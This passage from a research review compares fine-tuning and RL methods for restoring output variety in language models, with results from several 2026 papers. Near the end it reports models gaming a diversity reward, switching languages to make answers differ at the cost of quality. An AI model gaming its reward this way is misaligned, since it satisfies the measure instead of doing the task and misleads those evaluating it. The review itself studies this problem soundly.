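Gradient regularisation does not favour variety. A policy that always gives the same answer can have a very small gradient, because a slight change in its parameters does not change its output. The method also has no reference model whose range of answers it might preserve.

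### Training for variety

Better sampling methods can recover only part of the lost variety. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that good next tokens are mixed in with bad ones far down a model's ranking, so any rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens loses good ones or admits bad ones. This is a reason to change the training.

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of Olmo 3's loss of variety, but Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that it doesn't have to narrow a model. They measure the probability that two answers to the same prompt match, which is 0.30 for the reference model's four jokes and 1 for a policy with only one joke. This probability can differ between a model and its target population by at most the square root of the KL divergence from target to model, so a divergence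 of 0.01 allows a difference of at most 0.1.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on answers from three large surveys, which brought the models' variety close to that of the human respondents. Fine-tuning on human solutions to programming problems had the same effect, even on models that had been too varied at first. By the same logic, a model fine-tuned on answers from a few other models will end up about as narrow as those answers.

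Annotation-anchored training, from *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), is meant to keep the variety of the base model even when the fine-tuning data is narrow. During the initial training on ordinary text, short tags before each passage describe features such as its topic, location and characters. During fine-tuning, tags also appear before each answer, but the model learns only from the answer, so how it chooses tags should change little. To answer a prompt, the model first writes its own tags and then a response that fits them.

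In effect, this keeps the model close to the base model's distribution of subjects while letting its way of answering change. Stories from the 2.5-billion-parameter base model scored 8.56 on a measure of variety in setting, genre and similar features. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the score to 6.88, while the model with tags scored 8.30, recovering about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same with tags (62.3%) as without (62.4%).

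The method has to begin with the base model, because adding tags only during fine-tuning brought much less variety. That makes it expensive to adopt, since developers would need to tag an enormous body of text and train from scratch. The largest model in the experiment was also small by current standards.

In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune an existing model on answers from several teacher models. For each prompt, they select a set of answers that covers as many different features as possible. During fine-tuning, they add random noise to the internal representation of certain formatting tokens in the prompt. The model can learn to use the noise as a signal for which kind of answer to give, and fresh noise at the time of use then leads to different answers.

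For stories by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, diversity and judged quality, both out of 100, were:

| | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| PRISM without noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Most of the added diversity came from the choice of training answers, since the version without noise was nearly as diverse. The noise mainly raised quality, which is harder to explain if the noise serves to select among answers. PRISM needs several good teachers. Two language models did the grading.

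*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a mode-conditioned reinforcement learning method that keeps a KL penalty and rewards variety. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, under instructions that differ only in a number, such as "You are role 3." A reward model scores each answer. Answers above a quality threshold also earn a bonus for differing in meaning from the most similar of the other five. The threshold is based on the scores of five answers by the initial model to the same prompt. Users who want a single ordinary answer leave out the role.

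With Qwen3-8B and written reasoning turned off, average diversity on four open-ended tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.42. A separately trained measure of diversity rose only from 0.43 to 0.48. Quality improved on one of the three tasks with their own quality score and fell slightly on the other two. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but two of them account for more than four-fifths of that gain.

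With reasoning turned on, diversity rose more, from 0.17 to 0.70, but quality also fell more, from 4.90 to 3.39 on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests.

In one example, the prompt requested a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model produced *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles produced six different titles, but four were similar: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

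Models can also hack the diversity bonus. Without a penalty for mixing languages, some models switched languages to make their answers differ, and quality dropped. When *Forty Shades of Blue* trained a model on the diversity reward alone, the model gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered under the roles.

### Which methods faced both tests

Most of these experiments tested a method against reward hacking or measured its effect on variety, but not both:

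| Method | Tested against reward hacking | Measured variety |
|---|---|---|
| Separate likelihood and entropy weights | No | Yes |
| Rewarding rarity among correct answers | No | Yes |
| Chi-squared penalty | Yes | No |
| Reference resets | Yes | No |
| Dual penalty | Partly, with an independent judge | No |
| Gradient regularisation | Yes | No |
| Annotation-anchored training | No | Yes |
| PRISM | No | Yes |
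| MoDA | Partly, for the diversity bonus | Yes |

The tests of reward hacking score each answer separately, so a policy that always told the same good joke would pass them. Annotation-anchored training and PRISM restore variety through supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward to exploit, so their results don't show whether they resist reward hacking. Their variety might not survive later training on a flawed reward.

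MoDA comes closest to undergoing both tests, because it optimises a learned quality reward and its evaluation includes tasks with known answers. But a model could exploit that reward when writing stories without scoring lower in mathematics, and quality fell most on open-ended requests. A clearer test would track a gold reward and a measure of variety through the same training run.
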